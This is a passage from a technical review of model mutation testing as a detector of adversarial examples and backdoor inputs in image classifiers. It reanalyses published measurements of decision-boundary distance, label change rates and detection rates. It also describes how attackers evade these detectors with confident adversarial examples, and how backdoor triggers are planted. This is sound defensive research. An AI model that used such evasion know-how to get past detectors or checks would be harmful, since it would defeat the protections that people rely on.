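$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert \ge \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\, L}$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. This limit matters for detection. If an adversarial input has a large enough margin, and the scores don't react strongly to the weights, no mutation below a certain size can change its label. Running more mutants of that size would be pointless.

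Flipping a label often takes a much larger change than the lower limit. Evans and Tanner pruned a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, setting some of its weights to zero. For one image with a margin of 2.55, their estimate of $L$ was about 564, so no change smaller than 0.0032 could flip the label. With 16% of the weights pruned, the change had size 0.073 and the margin was still 1.23. The label flipped at 17%, with a change of 0.091, nearly 30 times the lower limit. This network contained a backdoor designed to activate under pruning, so an ordinary image might have kept its label under more pruning.

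For large networks, Evans and Tanner replace the exact formula with a first-order approximation, much like the one behind $r$. They applied it to Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, and found that its later layers were more sensitive than its earlier ones. They treat the approximation as a way to compare sensitivities, not as a guarantee, and the same caution applies to the flip probabilities above.

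### Inputs chosen for their sensitivity to the weights

Some researchers look for inputs that change label easily, to find out whether someone has tampered with a network. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024) describes two ways to find such inputs, by looking near the decision boundary or by looking for a large gradient with respect to the weights. These correspond to the top and bottom of the fraction that defines $r$.

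*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compared several kinds of input on three MNIST networks. The researchers altered each network in four ways: storing the weights less precisely, setting small weights to zero, training briefly on new data, and embedding a hidden mark of ownership. They then counted how many inputs in sets of 100 got a new label. In every case, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images did.

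Running FGSM with a step just large enough to fool the network on a small number of images produced inputs near the boundary. In one of the networks, setting small weights to zero changed the labels of up to 79% of these inputs, and adding the ownership mark changed the labels of 86%. Inputs just past the boundary were far more sensitive than normal ones to several kinds of weight change, which is good evidence for premise 4.

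It doesn't show that adversarial inputs in general are as sensitive. Le Merrer and Trédan kept the step small so that the inputs would stay near the boundary. Their step sizes were 0.04 to 0.14, compared with 0.35 in Wang and colleagues' MNIST experiments. A small step also succeeds only on images that were already easy to push across the boundary, so these inputs may have been unusually fragile even before the attack.

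*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne, Le Merrer, Trédan and colleagues (2026), extends the idea to language models. The method uses prompts for which two possible next tokens, or pieces of text, are nearly tied. At a low temperature setting, the model nearly always chooses its top-scoring token, so a tiny change in the weights can change the output by changing which of the two scores higher.

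They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes ever easier to detect if the top tokens are exactly tied, and nearly impossible to detect if one token is clearly ahead. The strength of the signal depends on the gradient with respect to the weights as well as on the tie, as in the estimate of the flip probability. In their tests, the method was as accurate as methods that see token probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that sees only the output.

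Le Merrer and Trédan also found sensitive inputs without looking for the boundary. They added a small random amount to every weight, in effect making a single mutant, and kept the test images whose labels changed. Briefly retraining the original network also changed the labels of up to half of these images, and setting its small weights to zero changed up to 39%. An input that changes label under one random mutation is therefore much more likely than average to do so under quite different changes to the weights. This helps explain why several mutation operators can detect the same attacks. But these images were unaltered, so sensitivity to the weights does not by itself indicate an attack.

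The last inputs were images in which every pixel was randomly black or white. They were the second most sensitive, behind the FGSM inputs near the boundary. In a separate test, on a network with an implanted backdoor, about 45% of the random images changed label, compared with 5% of ordinary test images. Nobody had moved the random images towards a boundary, but Le Merrer and Trédan reason that training has little influence on where the boundaries run far from the training data, so changes to the weights can shift the boundaries more easily there.

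This suggests another explanation for the high LCRs of FGSM images. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues let FGSM change every pixel by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, which produces images quite unlike the training digits. The labels of such images could be sensitive to changes in the weights even if the images were well past the boundary. The LCR would then detect them for a reason that has little to do with how small the alteration was.

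## Do adversarial examples lie near the boundary?

The near-boundary argument holds only if most adversarial inputs lie closer to the decision boundary than most normal inputs do. Wang and colleagues did not measure this, but two other papers did. Both defined distance as the smallest change to an input that alters its label, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Measurements in favour

*Attack as Defense* used CLEVER scores, which estimate how far an input can move before its label changes. CLEVER measures how steeply the network's class scores change at points sampled around the input, then uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest change nearby. For a given gap between class scores, a steeper change means a closer boundary. The experiment covered the first 100 test images of each dataset and adversarial versions of them. The table gives the average CLEVER scores with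 90% confidence intervals.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.56 ± 0.33 | 0.385 ± 0.185 |
| FGSM | 0.109 ± 0.051 | 0.274 ± 0.163 |
| JSMA | 0.055 ± 0.006 | 0.013 ± 0.002 |
| BIM | 0.026 ± 0.003 | 0.033 ± 0.003 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0004 ± 0.0001 | 0.0005 ± 0.0002 |

On MNIST, images from all four attacks were much closer to the boundary than normal images, by a factor of 33 for FGSM and almost 9,000 for Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10, FGSM images were about as far from the boundary as normal ones, and the confidence intervals overlap. The CIFAR-10 network labelled only 80.3% of test images correctly, and its normal images were already nine times closer to the boundary than those in MNIST. FGSM moves each image by a step of fixed size, which is less likely to bring an image even closer to the boundary when it starts nearby.

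The boundary nearest an adversarial image is usually the one it has just crossed. For Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST, the score was 0.0004 when the label could change to any class, and rose to 0.14 when it had to change to the least likely class. For normal images, it rose only from 3.56 to 3.84. This supports the idea that a small shift of the boundary can return an adversarial image to its correct label.

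The FGSM result on MNIST is harder to explain. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3, for a total $L_2$ change of as much as 8.4, yet its images ended up only about 0.1 from the boundary. FGSM doesn't minimise the alteration, so minimisation can't explain why the images are so close. One possibility is that a network divides the space more finely far from its training images.

The scores for normal MNIST images may also be too high. In a later test on the same 100 images, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded with an average $L_2$ change of 1.71, which is hard to reconcile with an average distance of 3.56 unless the two tests used different networks or different measures of distance. An error of that size would not remove the gap between normal and adversarial images on MNIST, but it could easily matter on CIFAR-10, where the gap for FGSM is small.

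### Measurements against

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured the distance from CIFAR-10 images to the nearest decision boundary by running DeepFool from each image and then using binary search to find where the label changed. The mean distance was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for normal ones. Roth et al. conclude that a difference in distance can't explain why adversarial examples are detectable.

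Roth and colleagues' default attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is BIM started from a random point within the allowed range. It could change each pixel by at most 8/255 and ran for a fixed 20 steps. The default network had seven layers and was 93.8% accurate. They chose 8/255 because it was the smallest limit at which almost every attack succeeded, so they were not trying to make images that lay unusually far from the boundary.

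The attack nevertheless went well past the boundary. Along the straight line from a normal image to its adversarial version, the label changed 43% of the way on average, compared with about 98% for DeepFool. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing every value by 8/255 moves the image an $L_2$ distance of 1.74. An image that used this full allowance would cross the boundary after about 0.75 and end up about 1.0 further along. The nearest boundary, at a distance of 0.37, was therefore usually in another direction.

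### How much the stopping rule explains

These results conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. On CIFAR-10, neither paper found that an attack with a fixed budget and no early stop produced images clearly closer to the boundary than normal ones. That attack was FGSM in *Attack as Defense* and PGD in *The Odds are Odd*.

BIM is the most useful comparison because it is nearly the same algorithm as PGD. In *Attack as Defense*, BIM could change each pixel by up to 0.05, more than 8/255 (0.031), yet its images were 12 times closer to the boundary than normal ones. The experiment used a variant called "bim-a", from the code of Feinman and colleagues. Roth and colleagues describe the other variant, BIM-B, as PGD with a fixed number of iterations, which suggests that bim-a stops when the label changes. If so, almost the same attack produces images much closer to the boundary than normal ones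 when it stops early, and slightly further away when it continues.

This comparison isn't controlled, because the two networks differed in accuracy by more than 13 percentage points and CLEVER and DeepFool estimate distance in different ways. A controlled test would run both versions of the attack on one network and estimate distance with one method.

Li and colleagues did compare several attacks on the same network, though they measured something other than distance. Their "input sensitivity" is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the loss calculated for the predicted label. For two classes, it is

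$$\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert = (1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert$$

where $p$ is the confidence and $g$ the margin. At the boundary, $1-p$ is 0.5. At a confidence of 99.9%, it is 0.001. An input just past the boundary therefore tends to have a high sensitivity, and one with a confident label tends to have a low one.

They trained one detector on these gradients and another on the images themselves. The table shows their AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

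| Attack | Detector using gradients | Detector using images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| FGSM | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| PGD, targeted | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The gradient detector did well on attacks that minimise the $L_2$ change, but the image detector missed them because the changes were too small. On PGD, the image detector did well and the gradient detector did poorly. Targeted PGD was especially hard to detect from gradients, probably because it keeps raising the target's probability after the label has changed. FGSM is an exception to this pattern, because the gradient detector did well on it even though it takes a fixed step instead of minimising the change. Input sensitivity also depends on how steep the scores are, so it can be high for an image that isn't particularly close to the boundary.

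### Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST

Closeness to the boundary does not seem to determine how often mutants relabel an image. Judging by CLEVER scores, Carlini-Wagner images were by far the closest to the boundary on MNIST, with scores about 270 times smaller than FGSM's. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, they had the lowest average LCR of the five attacks on MNIST, at every mutation rate and with every operator.

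One explanation is that these images were very close to the boundary in input space, but their labels were not especially sensitive to changes in the network's weights. Another is that the two experiments used different Carlini-Wagner images. Both set $\kappa$ to 0, but $c$, which controls how much the attack prioritizes changing the label, was 0.02 for the CLEVER scores and 0.6 for the LCRs.

When $\kappa$ is 0, a larger $c$ shouldn't push an image further past the boundary, because the attack gains nothing once the label has changed. But the attack moves in finite steps, and a larger $c$ could make it overshoot. Wang and colleagues' version failed in 257 of its 1,000 attempts on MNIST, so it may not have searched thoroughly for a suitable $c$.

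*Attack as Defense* tested the same detectors on both sets of images, which lets us compare these explanations. The detectors count the steps needed to attack an image again and never alter the weights. The table shows their AUROCs on MNIST, with BIM as the second attack, alongside those of the LCR on Wang and colleagues' images.

| Images | $c$ = 0.02: second attack | $c$ = 0.6: second attack | $c$ = 0.6: LCR |
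|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| DeepFool | – | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Black-box | – | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| FGSM | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| BIM | 1.000 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.958 |

With the same detector, Carlini-Wagner images were the easiest to detect in the first set-up and the hardest in the second. In the second set-up, the input-based detector and two of the other three versions ranked all five attacks in the same order as the LCR.

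This makes it less likely that the low LCRs come from a special mismatch between inputs and weights. Wang and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner images also looked relatively robust when another attack altered the inputs. They were probably further past the boundary than the images with the tiny CLEVER scores. That would also explain why their LCRs were well below the roughly 50% expected at the boundary.

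The difference in $c$ may not be the cause, because the two set-ups also used separately trained networks and different software, and the settings of the other attacks varied. AUROC does not measure distance. Settling the question would require CLEVER scores and LCRs for the same images on the same network.

### Why random changes seldom relabel a normal image

Normal images can also be close to a boundary, yet random changes rarely push them across it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a theorem about this. Suppose an input with $n$ dimensions is at a distance $\epsilon$ from a flat boundary, and a random change moves it to a point chosen uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta \ge \epsilon$ around it. The probability that its label changes is at most

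$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For a fixed ratio of $\epsilon$ to $\delta$, this limit shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions $n$ grows, because nearly all random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost parallel to the boundary. A random change of length $\delta$ typically moves the input only about $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ towards or away from the boundary.

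If an MNIST image, which has 784 dimensions, is at a distance of 1 from the boundary, a random change of up to 5 would relabel it with a probability of at most one in 18 million, although a well-aimed change of just over 1 would succeed every time. Random noise is therefore a very inefficient way to test whether an attacker could easily fool the network on a given image.

The detector, however, has to recognise an image after it has been attacked. Suppose DeepFool has moved the same image across the boundary and stopped 0.02 past it. The same random noise would now change its label about 46% of the time. Sutton and colleagues likewise find that random changes are effective at changing the labels of inputs that lie almost exactly on the boundary, however many dimensions there are. If an attacker instead moved the image 1 past the boundary, noise would be as unlikely to change its label as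 it was before the attack.

Real boundaries are not flat. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, found a small successful attack on each image, and then tried 2,000 random changes to the image. When these were up to five times as large as the attack, at least one changed the label for a median of 2.6% of the attackable test images. At ten times the size, the figure was 40.6%, whereas the theorem would allow only about 0.02% for a flat boundary. The real boundaries may have curved towards the images in some directions, or the attacks may not have found the shortest way across. Even so, for most images, none of the 2,000 changes altered the label.

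Sutton and colleagues' theorem is about inputs, but the geometry is the same for weights. For a given image, the settings of the weights at which its label switches form a surface in weight space. If that surface is flat near the original weights, the formula applies, with $n$ as the number of weights and $\epsilon$ as the smallest change to the weights that flips the label. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Using this as $\delta$ gives, for large $n$,

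$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{n\sigma^2}\right)^{n/2} \approx \frac{1}{2}e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad r = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

This is the same $r$ as in the estimate of the flip probability, and the number of weights no longer appears. Adding weights makes a flip rarer if the total size of the mutation stays fixed, but not if the noise on each weight stays fixed. At $r = 3$, the limit on the flip probability is 0.56%, and the estimate is 0.13%.

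The theorem therefore also applies to small noise spread evenly across the weights, provided the surface is roughly flat. The same principle probably holds for the detector's mutants, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them because they have large changes in a few places and must pass the accuracy filter.

### Curved boundaries and stability under noise

Adversarial images can be sensitive to noise without being close to the boundary. Roth and colleagues' own detector adds noise to an image and measures whether the scores shift towards another class. On the same seven-layer network, it caught 95% of PGD images with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. They found that the correct class surrounds an adversarial image in most directions, so the wrong class occupies a cone-shaped region. Random noise tends to move the image out of this region.

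Noise usually raised the probability of the correct class without making it the highest. A detector that uses scores can pick up this shift, but the LCR may miss it because it only counts label changes.

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measure stability under noise directly. An image's persistence is the largest standard deviation of Gaussian noise at which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the image's label. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be about 1.9 times the distance to it, so two images equally far from it on opposite sides would have the same persistence.

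On a path from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version labelled "indigo bunting", persistence instead dropped sharply at the boundary. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the correct class. If so, an adversarial image could be less stable than a normal one at the same distance from the boundary. On VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, persistence across many goldfinch photographs averaged 0.0145 for normal images and 0.0012 for adversarial images made with PGD.

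The result was different for very simple networks. Bell and colleagues attacked a range of MNIST networks with L-BFGS, an early method that looks for small changes.

| MNIST network | Accuracy | Persistence, normal | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, strong penalty on large weights | 86.9% | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Single layer, weak penalty | 92.1% | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 97.6% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
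| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.79 | 0.093 |

In the single-layer networks, adversarial images were more stable than normal ones. These networks were hard to fool with small changes, and the changes that succeeded were large enough to put the images well inside the wrong class. A detector that flagged images for being unstable under input noise would rank the normal images as more suspicious than the adversarial ones. Adversarial images are therefore not always less stable than normal ones, even when the attack tries to keep the change small.

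Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how close normal images are to a boundary. For each of 100 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and repeated this until they had 50 directions. In an ordinarily trained network, the shortest change found reduced accuracy from 95.25% to 51.43% at an $L_2$ distance of 0.1, and to 1.91% at 0.25. About 98% of the normal images were therefore within 0.25 of a boundary.

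The boundary was close in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, it was within 0.25 for 89% of the images. Paiton and colleagues argue that adversarial examples therefore can't be isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary. But 50 directions are very few out of 3,072, which helps explain why random noise seldom produces an adversarial example. In a network with adversarial training, only 12% of the images were within 0.25 of a boundary.

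### Distance as a setting of the attack

On a network like this, the normal image is already near the boundary before the attack. For the LCR to distinguish the adversarial image from the normal one, the adversarial image usually has to be even closer to the boundary, or the scores around it have to be unusually sensitive to changes in the weights.

An attacker can control how far adversarial examples lie from the boundary. When *Attack as Defense* raised the Carlini-Wagner attack's $\kappa$ from 0 to 8, the average CLEVER score rose from almost 0 to 0.17 on MNIST and to 0.13 on CIFAR-10. This required larger changes to the images, and the average $L_2$ change rose from 1.71 to 2.53 on MNIST and from 0.41 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial images were still closer to the boundary than the normal images in the earlier measurements.

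An adversarial input need not lie near the boundary; its distance depends on how the attacker runs the attack. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 per colour value permits an $L_2$ change of up to 1.74, about seven times the distance within which Paiton and colleagues found a boundary for nearly every image. An attack that stops at the first wrong label leaves most of that range unused, but an attacker who wants a more stable wrong label can use the rest to move the input further past the boundary.

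## Adversarial examples deep inside the wrong class

The sequential test uses only the label change rate (LCR), which is how often mutants disagree with the original network's label. An adversarial example passes if its LCR is as low as a normal image's. In the earlier example with noise on the last layer, an input with a margin of 3 changed label in about 1.7% of mutants. With a margin of 6, it would change in about one mutant in 90,000. A correctly labelled image with the same margin and the same sensitivity to the weights would have the same LCR, so the test could not distinguish the two, however many mutants it used.

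### Detection rates for confident mistakes

Chen and colleagues looked for this failure in 2021. Their detector, Graph-Guided Testing (GGT), uses heavily pruned and retrained networks instead of mutants, and they expected its advantage to be biggest on adversarial examples far from the decision boundary. They picked 500 adversarial examples, regardless of attack, for which the classifier assigned the wrong label a probability above 0.9. The table shows how many adversarial examples model mutation testing caught.

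| Dataset | All adversarial examples | Confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.74% | 58.70% |
| SVHN | 44.79% | 32.55% |

When Chen and colleagues allowed at most 20 mutants per input, the method caught almost none of the high-confidence adversarial examples. GGT's detection rate hardly depended on confidence.

The table understates the difference between confident and less confident examples, because the first column covers all examples, including the confident ones. If half of the CIFAR-10 examples had a confidence above 0.9, the detector must have caught about 91% of the rest. On SVHN, confidence explains only a small part of the failure, since the detector missed 55% of all adversarial examples, compared with 67% of the confident ones.

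### Other reasons for the low detection rates

Chen and colleagues compared the method with their own, and some of their choices made it look worse than it had in 2019. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues caught 90.6% of adversarial inputs with Neuron Activation Inverse. The two experiments used different networks, attacks and mutation rates, so Chen and colleagues' lower figure of 74.74% doesn't mean that either result is wrong.

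Chen and colleagues stopped at 100 mutants instead of 500, which probably matters a lot. At the 2019 thresholds, 100 mutants are too few to pass any input, so most of the misses were probably inputs for which the test was still inconclusive. More mutants might have caught some of them. The result with 20 mutants is even weaker evidence about confidence, because few adversarial examples of any kind would reach the minimum of 15 label changes.

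The AUROC figures also suggest that the verdicts didn't use all the information in the LCR. For Neuron Activation Inverse on SVHN, AUROC averaged about 0.92 and ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 across the groups of inputs. If the ROC curve has the usual symmetrical shape, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to detecting about 76% of adversarial inputs at a false alarm rate of 10%, or 63% at 5%. A detection rate of 45% is lower than both, so the threshold and the limit on mutants probably caused some of the misses.

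Another part may come from the choice of operator. Besides Neuron Activation Inverse, Chen and colleagues used Gaussian Fuzzing, whose AUROC on SVHN averaged only 0.77. The detection rates for confident examples don't correspond to whole numbers of images out of 500, which suggests they are averages over the two operators or over several runs. If they are averages over operators, Gaussian Fuzzing would have lowered the SVHN result.

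It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from confidence itself. Few DeepFool images should have a confidence above 0.9, because they lie just past the boundary, while FGSM images can lie much further in. The confident group therefore probably contained a larger share of FGSM images, which were already harder to detect than most others on SVHN. A fairer test would compare confident and less confident examples from the same attack.

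However, the experiment may underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do. Chen and colleagues selected examples that happened to have high confidence, and a confidence of 0.9 is possible with a margin of only 2.2. An attacker who sets the Carlini-Wagner attack's $\kappa$ to 20 requires a margin about nine times as large.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to confident examples lying further from the boundary, but they didn't measure any distances, and confidence is a poor substitute for measuring them. Their result is good evidence that model mutation testing catches fewer confident examples, but weaker evidence for their explanation.

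### Which attacks produce confident examples

Ordinary attacks can produce confident adversarial examples without being designed to. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared the margins of 500 clean images with those of images from several attacks. Margins were low for DDN, which makes very small changes, and high for PGD, which took 10 steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.03.

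The confident PGD images were also the easiest for other kinds of detector to catch. On ImageNet, four earlier detectors had accuracies of 96% to nearly 100% on PGD images, but only 61% to 70% on DDN images. These detectors look for signs such as odd patterns in the pixels or unusual activity inside the network. Larger changes to an image tend to make these signs more obvious. The 2017 detector paper *SafetyNet* similarly reports that confident adversarial examples produced more abnormal activity in the network and were easier to detect than less confident ones.

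A detector of this kind could therefore cover some of the inputs that mutants miss, but several of these detectors learn from examples of attacks. SRM, a technique originally meant for finding messages hidden in images, was 99.7% accurate on PGD images from ImageNet but often little better than guessing on attacks it hadn't trained on. Model mutation testing doesn't have this problem because it needs no adversarial examples.

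### Confidence and disagreement as separate measures

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, treated confidence and stability as separate properties of an input. They measured confidence as the probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up, here called the probability gap. To measure stability, they ran the network 50 or 100 times with dropout, which switches off random neurons, and calculated the share of runs in which the label differed from the original. The LCR is the same kind of share, but uses mutants instead of dropout.

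They made 9,000 adversarial examples with each of four attacks, for each of four networks. They also used two testing tools, DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, which change images at random and keep the changes that produce new activity in the network. The table shows the averages for NIN, a CIFAR-10 network with 88.2% accuracy.

| Inputs | Probability gap | Disagreement under dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.953 | 5.4% |
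| BIM | 0.007 | 77.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.013 | 77.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.027 | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 0.083 | 67.9% |
| TensorFuzz | 0.384 | 61.5% |
| DeepHunter, two versions | 0.571 and 0.608 | 38.0% and 35.2% |

The attacks typically left the top two classes almost tied. Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks lower the correct class's probability gradually and stop once another class overtakes it. This also explains why BIM gave such low gaps here, while PGD, which is nearly the same algorithm, gave high margins in the comparison with DDN. With the testing tools, however, a single random change can reduce the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.10, which puts the image well inside the wrong class.

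Against attacks that stop this early, running many altered networks may be unnecessary. The probability gap, which takes a single run of the original network, had a higher AUROC than dropout disagreement in all 16 combinations of attack and network. The difference was small on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but for BIM on MobileNet, an ImageNet network, the probability gap had an AUROC of 0.9995 and dropout disagreement had 0.867. If the probability gap also outperforms mutants on these attacks, mutants are most useful for adversarial examples that the network labels confidently but that still change label under mutation.

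### Inputs with uncommon patterns

The two measures together give four categories. Normal images usually have a large gap and low disagreement, and images from ordinary attacks usually have a small gap and high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues wanted examples of the other two combinations, as well as adversarial images that look normal by both measures and correctly labelled images that look adversarial by both. They counted a gap above 0.7 as large and one below 0.3 as small, and disagreement above 60% as high and below 40% as low.

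They started from 200 correctly labelled images for each network and searched automatically for altered versions with the desired pattern. The search could change each pixel by up to 0.3, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. This is nearly ten times the limit of 8/255 that Roth and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so the changes may not have been subtle. The table shows what the search found on NIN.

| Probability gap | Disagreement under dropout | Correctly labelled | Adversarial |
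|---|---|---|---|
| Large | High | 10 | 184 |
| Small | Low | 176 | 22 |
| Small | High | 58 | Usual pattern |
| Large | Low | Usual pattern | 165 |

The 165 adversarial images in the last row are the most worrying, because they resemble normal images by both measures. The search found such an image for 82.5% of the starting images on NIN, 46.5% on ResNet-20 (another CIFAR-10 network) and 37% on MobileNet. On LeNet-5, the MNIST network, it found only one.

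Even these images were less stable than normal ones. Their average disagreement on NIN was 24.5%, compared with 5.4% for normal images, and the results on ResNet-20 were similar. The 40% cut-off is high, so a dropout detector with a lower threshold might have caught many of them.

### How model mutation testing handled them

Zhang and colleagues then tried several defences, including Wang and colleagues' method, which they cite and call "mutation-based". This method changed the networks rather than the inputs. The table shows how often it was correct. "Common" inputs are normal images and images from the four standard attacks, and "uncommon" inputs are those the search found.

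| Network | Dataset | Common inputs | Uncommon inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 10.1% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 97.0% | 39.0% |
| MobileNet | ImageNet | 86.5% | 54.9% |

Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that uncommon inputs bypassed this defence on NIN 97.5% of the time, and common ones 5.5%. This seems to be a slip, because their results give 97.5% as the defence's success rate on common inputs and 5.5% as its success rate on uncommon ones. The defence was wrong about 94.5% of the uncommon inputs and 2.5% of the common ones.

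The 94.5% error rate includes false alarms as well as missed attacks, so it isn't an attack success rate. Of the 615 uncommon inputs on NIN, 244 still had the correct label, and any error on those was a false alarm. The rate also doesn't estimate how often the detector would fail in ordinary use, because the inputs were chosen for their unusual patterns.

The totals still suggest that mutants and dropout tend to relabel different inputs. The defence was right about only 34 of the 615 inputs, so it must have missed at least 150 of the 184 adversarial images with a large gap and high disagreement, even though dropout changed their labels 91% of the time on average. It must also have flagged at least 142 of the 176 correctly labelled images with a small gap and low disagreement, although dropout changed their labels less than 10% of the time.

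A detector that flagged every input with a small gap and passed the rest would have been correct on 32 of the 615 inputs, or 5.2%, very close to the measured 5.5%. Flagging every input with high dropout disagreement instead would have been correct 58.5% of the time. On ResNet-20, the two rules give 7.8% and 63.2%, and the measured figure was 10.1%. On both CIFAR-10 networks, the mutants' results seem to have tracked confidence much more closely than dropout disagreement. Neither rule explains the results on LeNet-5 and MobileNet.

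The test uses only label changes, so it flags even a high-confidence input if enough mutants change its label. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, model mutation testing still caught 58.7% of the confident examples on CIFAR-10, and the ones it caught must have had high LCRs. The detector misses an adversarial example when the example's label is stable under the mutations the detector uses. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that confidence and this kind of stability often occur together, but they also show that an input can be stable under small mutations and unstable under dropout.

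This isn't simply because dropout disturbs the network more. Dropout changed the labels of normal images on NIN 5.4% of the time, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues measured for mutants on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues selected these images for being unstable under dropout, so other confident examples may be stable under it. But such images suggest that altering the network in different ways could matter as much as altering it more.

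Other defences handled the uncommon inputs on NIN better. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's output on an image with its output on simplified versions, fell from 90.5% to 66.3%. Defensive distillation fell from 93.0% to 78.6%. However, distillation trains a new network, so inputs found by searching the original network may not have the same pattern on the new one.

### Backdoor inputs and the reversed test

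Backdoor inputs are a more extreme case of a stable wrong label. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the training images and labeling those images as a chosen target class. The trained network assigns images with the trigger to the target class but works normally on other images.

Jin and colleagues planted backdoors in networks that classify handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. For the digits, they added a white 4-by-4-pixel square to 6,000 training images and labelled those images "1". They argue that backdoor inputs should lie further from the decision boundary than adversarial examples, because the same trigger has to work on every image, while an adversarial change only has to push a single image across.

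One experiment compared 500 normal, 500 Carlini-Wagner and 500 backdoor images at two mutation strengths. Small mutations often changed the labels of Carlini-Wagner images but seldom those of the other two groups. With larger mutations, most normal images changed label too, while backdoor images tended to keep theirs. This is why the reversed test flags inputs with a low LCR.

Jin and colleagues suggest running the two tests in sequence. The detector first checks inputs for a high LCR under light mutation, then checks the rest for a low LCR under heavy mutation. The table shows the AUROC for each part.

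| Network and trigger | Carlini-Wagner images, light mutation | Backdoor images, heavy mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 0.976 | 0.927 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.939 | 0.818 |
| Faces, square | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.849 | 0.808 |

The reversed test worked, but not perfectly, because some backdoor images also changed label under heavy mutation. A detector that compared each image's internal features with those of normal images did better on the first three triggers, with an AUROC above 0.99 on each. Replacing the mutations with dropout worked on the traffic-sign and face networks but failed on the digit network. Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to that network's small size, since only a few neurons carry the backdoor and dropout can easily disable them.

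Later work uses the same principle with other changes to the network. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used dropout to find backdoor images in training data. On CIFAR-10, at a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of predictions for normal images changed class, while almost none did for backdoor images. Measuring only how much the probabilities varied did not always separate the two, because under WaNet, an attack whose trigger differs from image to image, they sometimes varied as much for backdoor images as for normal ones.

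In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) multiplied some of the network's parameters by 1.5, starting near the output and including more layers until the network mislabelled over 60% of normal images. They made five such networks and averaged their confidence in the original label. This confidence stayed high for backdoor images, and the AUROC averaged 0.97 to 0.99 on three datasets. Because the score uses probabilities, it can fall before the label changes.

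### Could the reversed test catch deep adversarial examples?

Heavy mutation could in principle expose an adversarial example that is more stable than normal images. Suppose a normal image has an $r$ of 3 and an adversarial one has an $r$ of 6. Under light mutation, the normal image changes label in 0.13% of mutants and the adversarial one practically never does, so a detector can't distinguish them. With six times as much noise, the values of $r$ fall to 0.5 and 1. The normal image then changes label in 31% of mutants and the adversarial one in 16%, a difference that 100 mutants would usually reveal. The estimate isn't reliable for changes this large, but the example shows why the reversed test needs heavy mutation.

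Jin and colleagues didn't try the reversed test on confident adversarial examples, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work as well on them as it did on backdoors. A backdoor image is stable because training taught the network to associate the trigger with a label. Hou and colleagues found that in a network without a backdoor, confidence in images with the trigger fell about as fast as confidence in normal images. Adversarial examples don't rely on a trigger learned in training.

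Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the same. Their confident adversarial images on the two CIFAR-10 networks were less stable under dropout than normal images, even when the search had selected for low disagreement. A reversed test would miss inputs like these. Heavier or different alterations to the network might still expose them, but only if the detector flags high disagreement, as the original test does.

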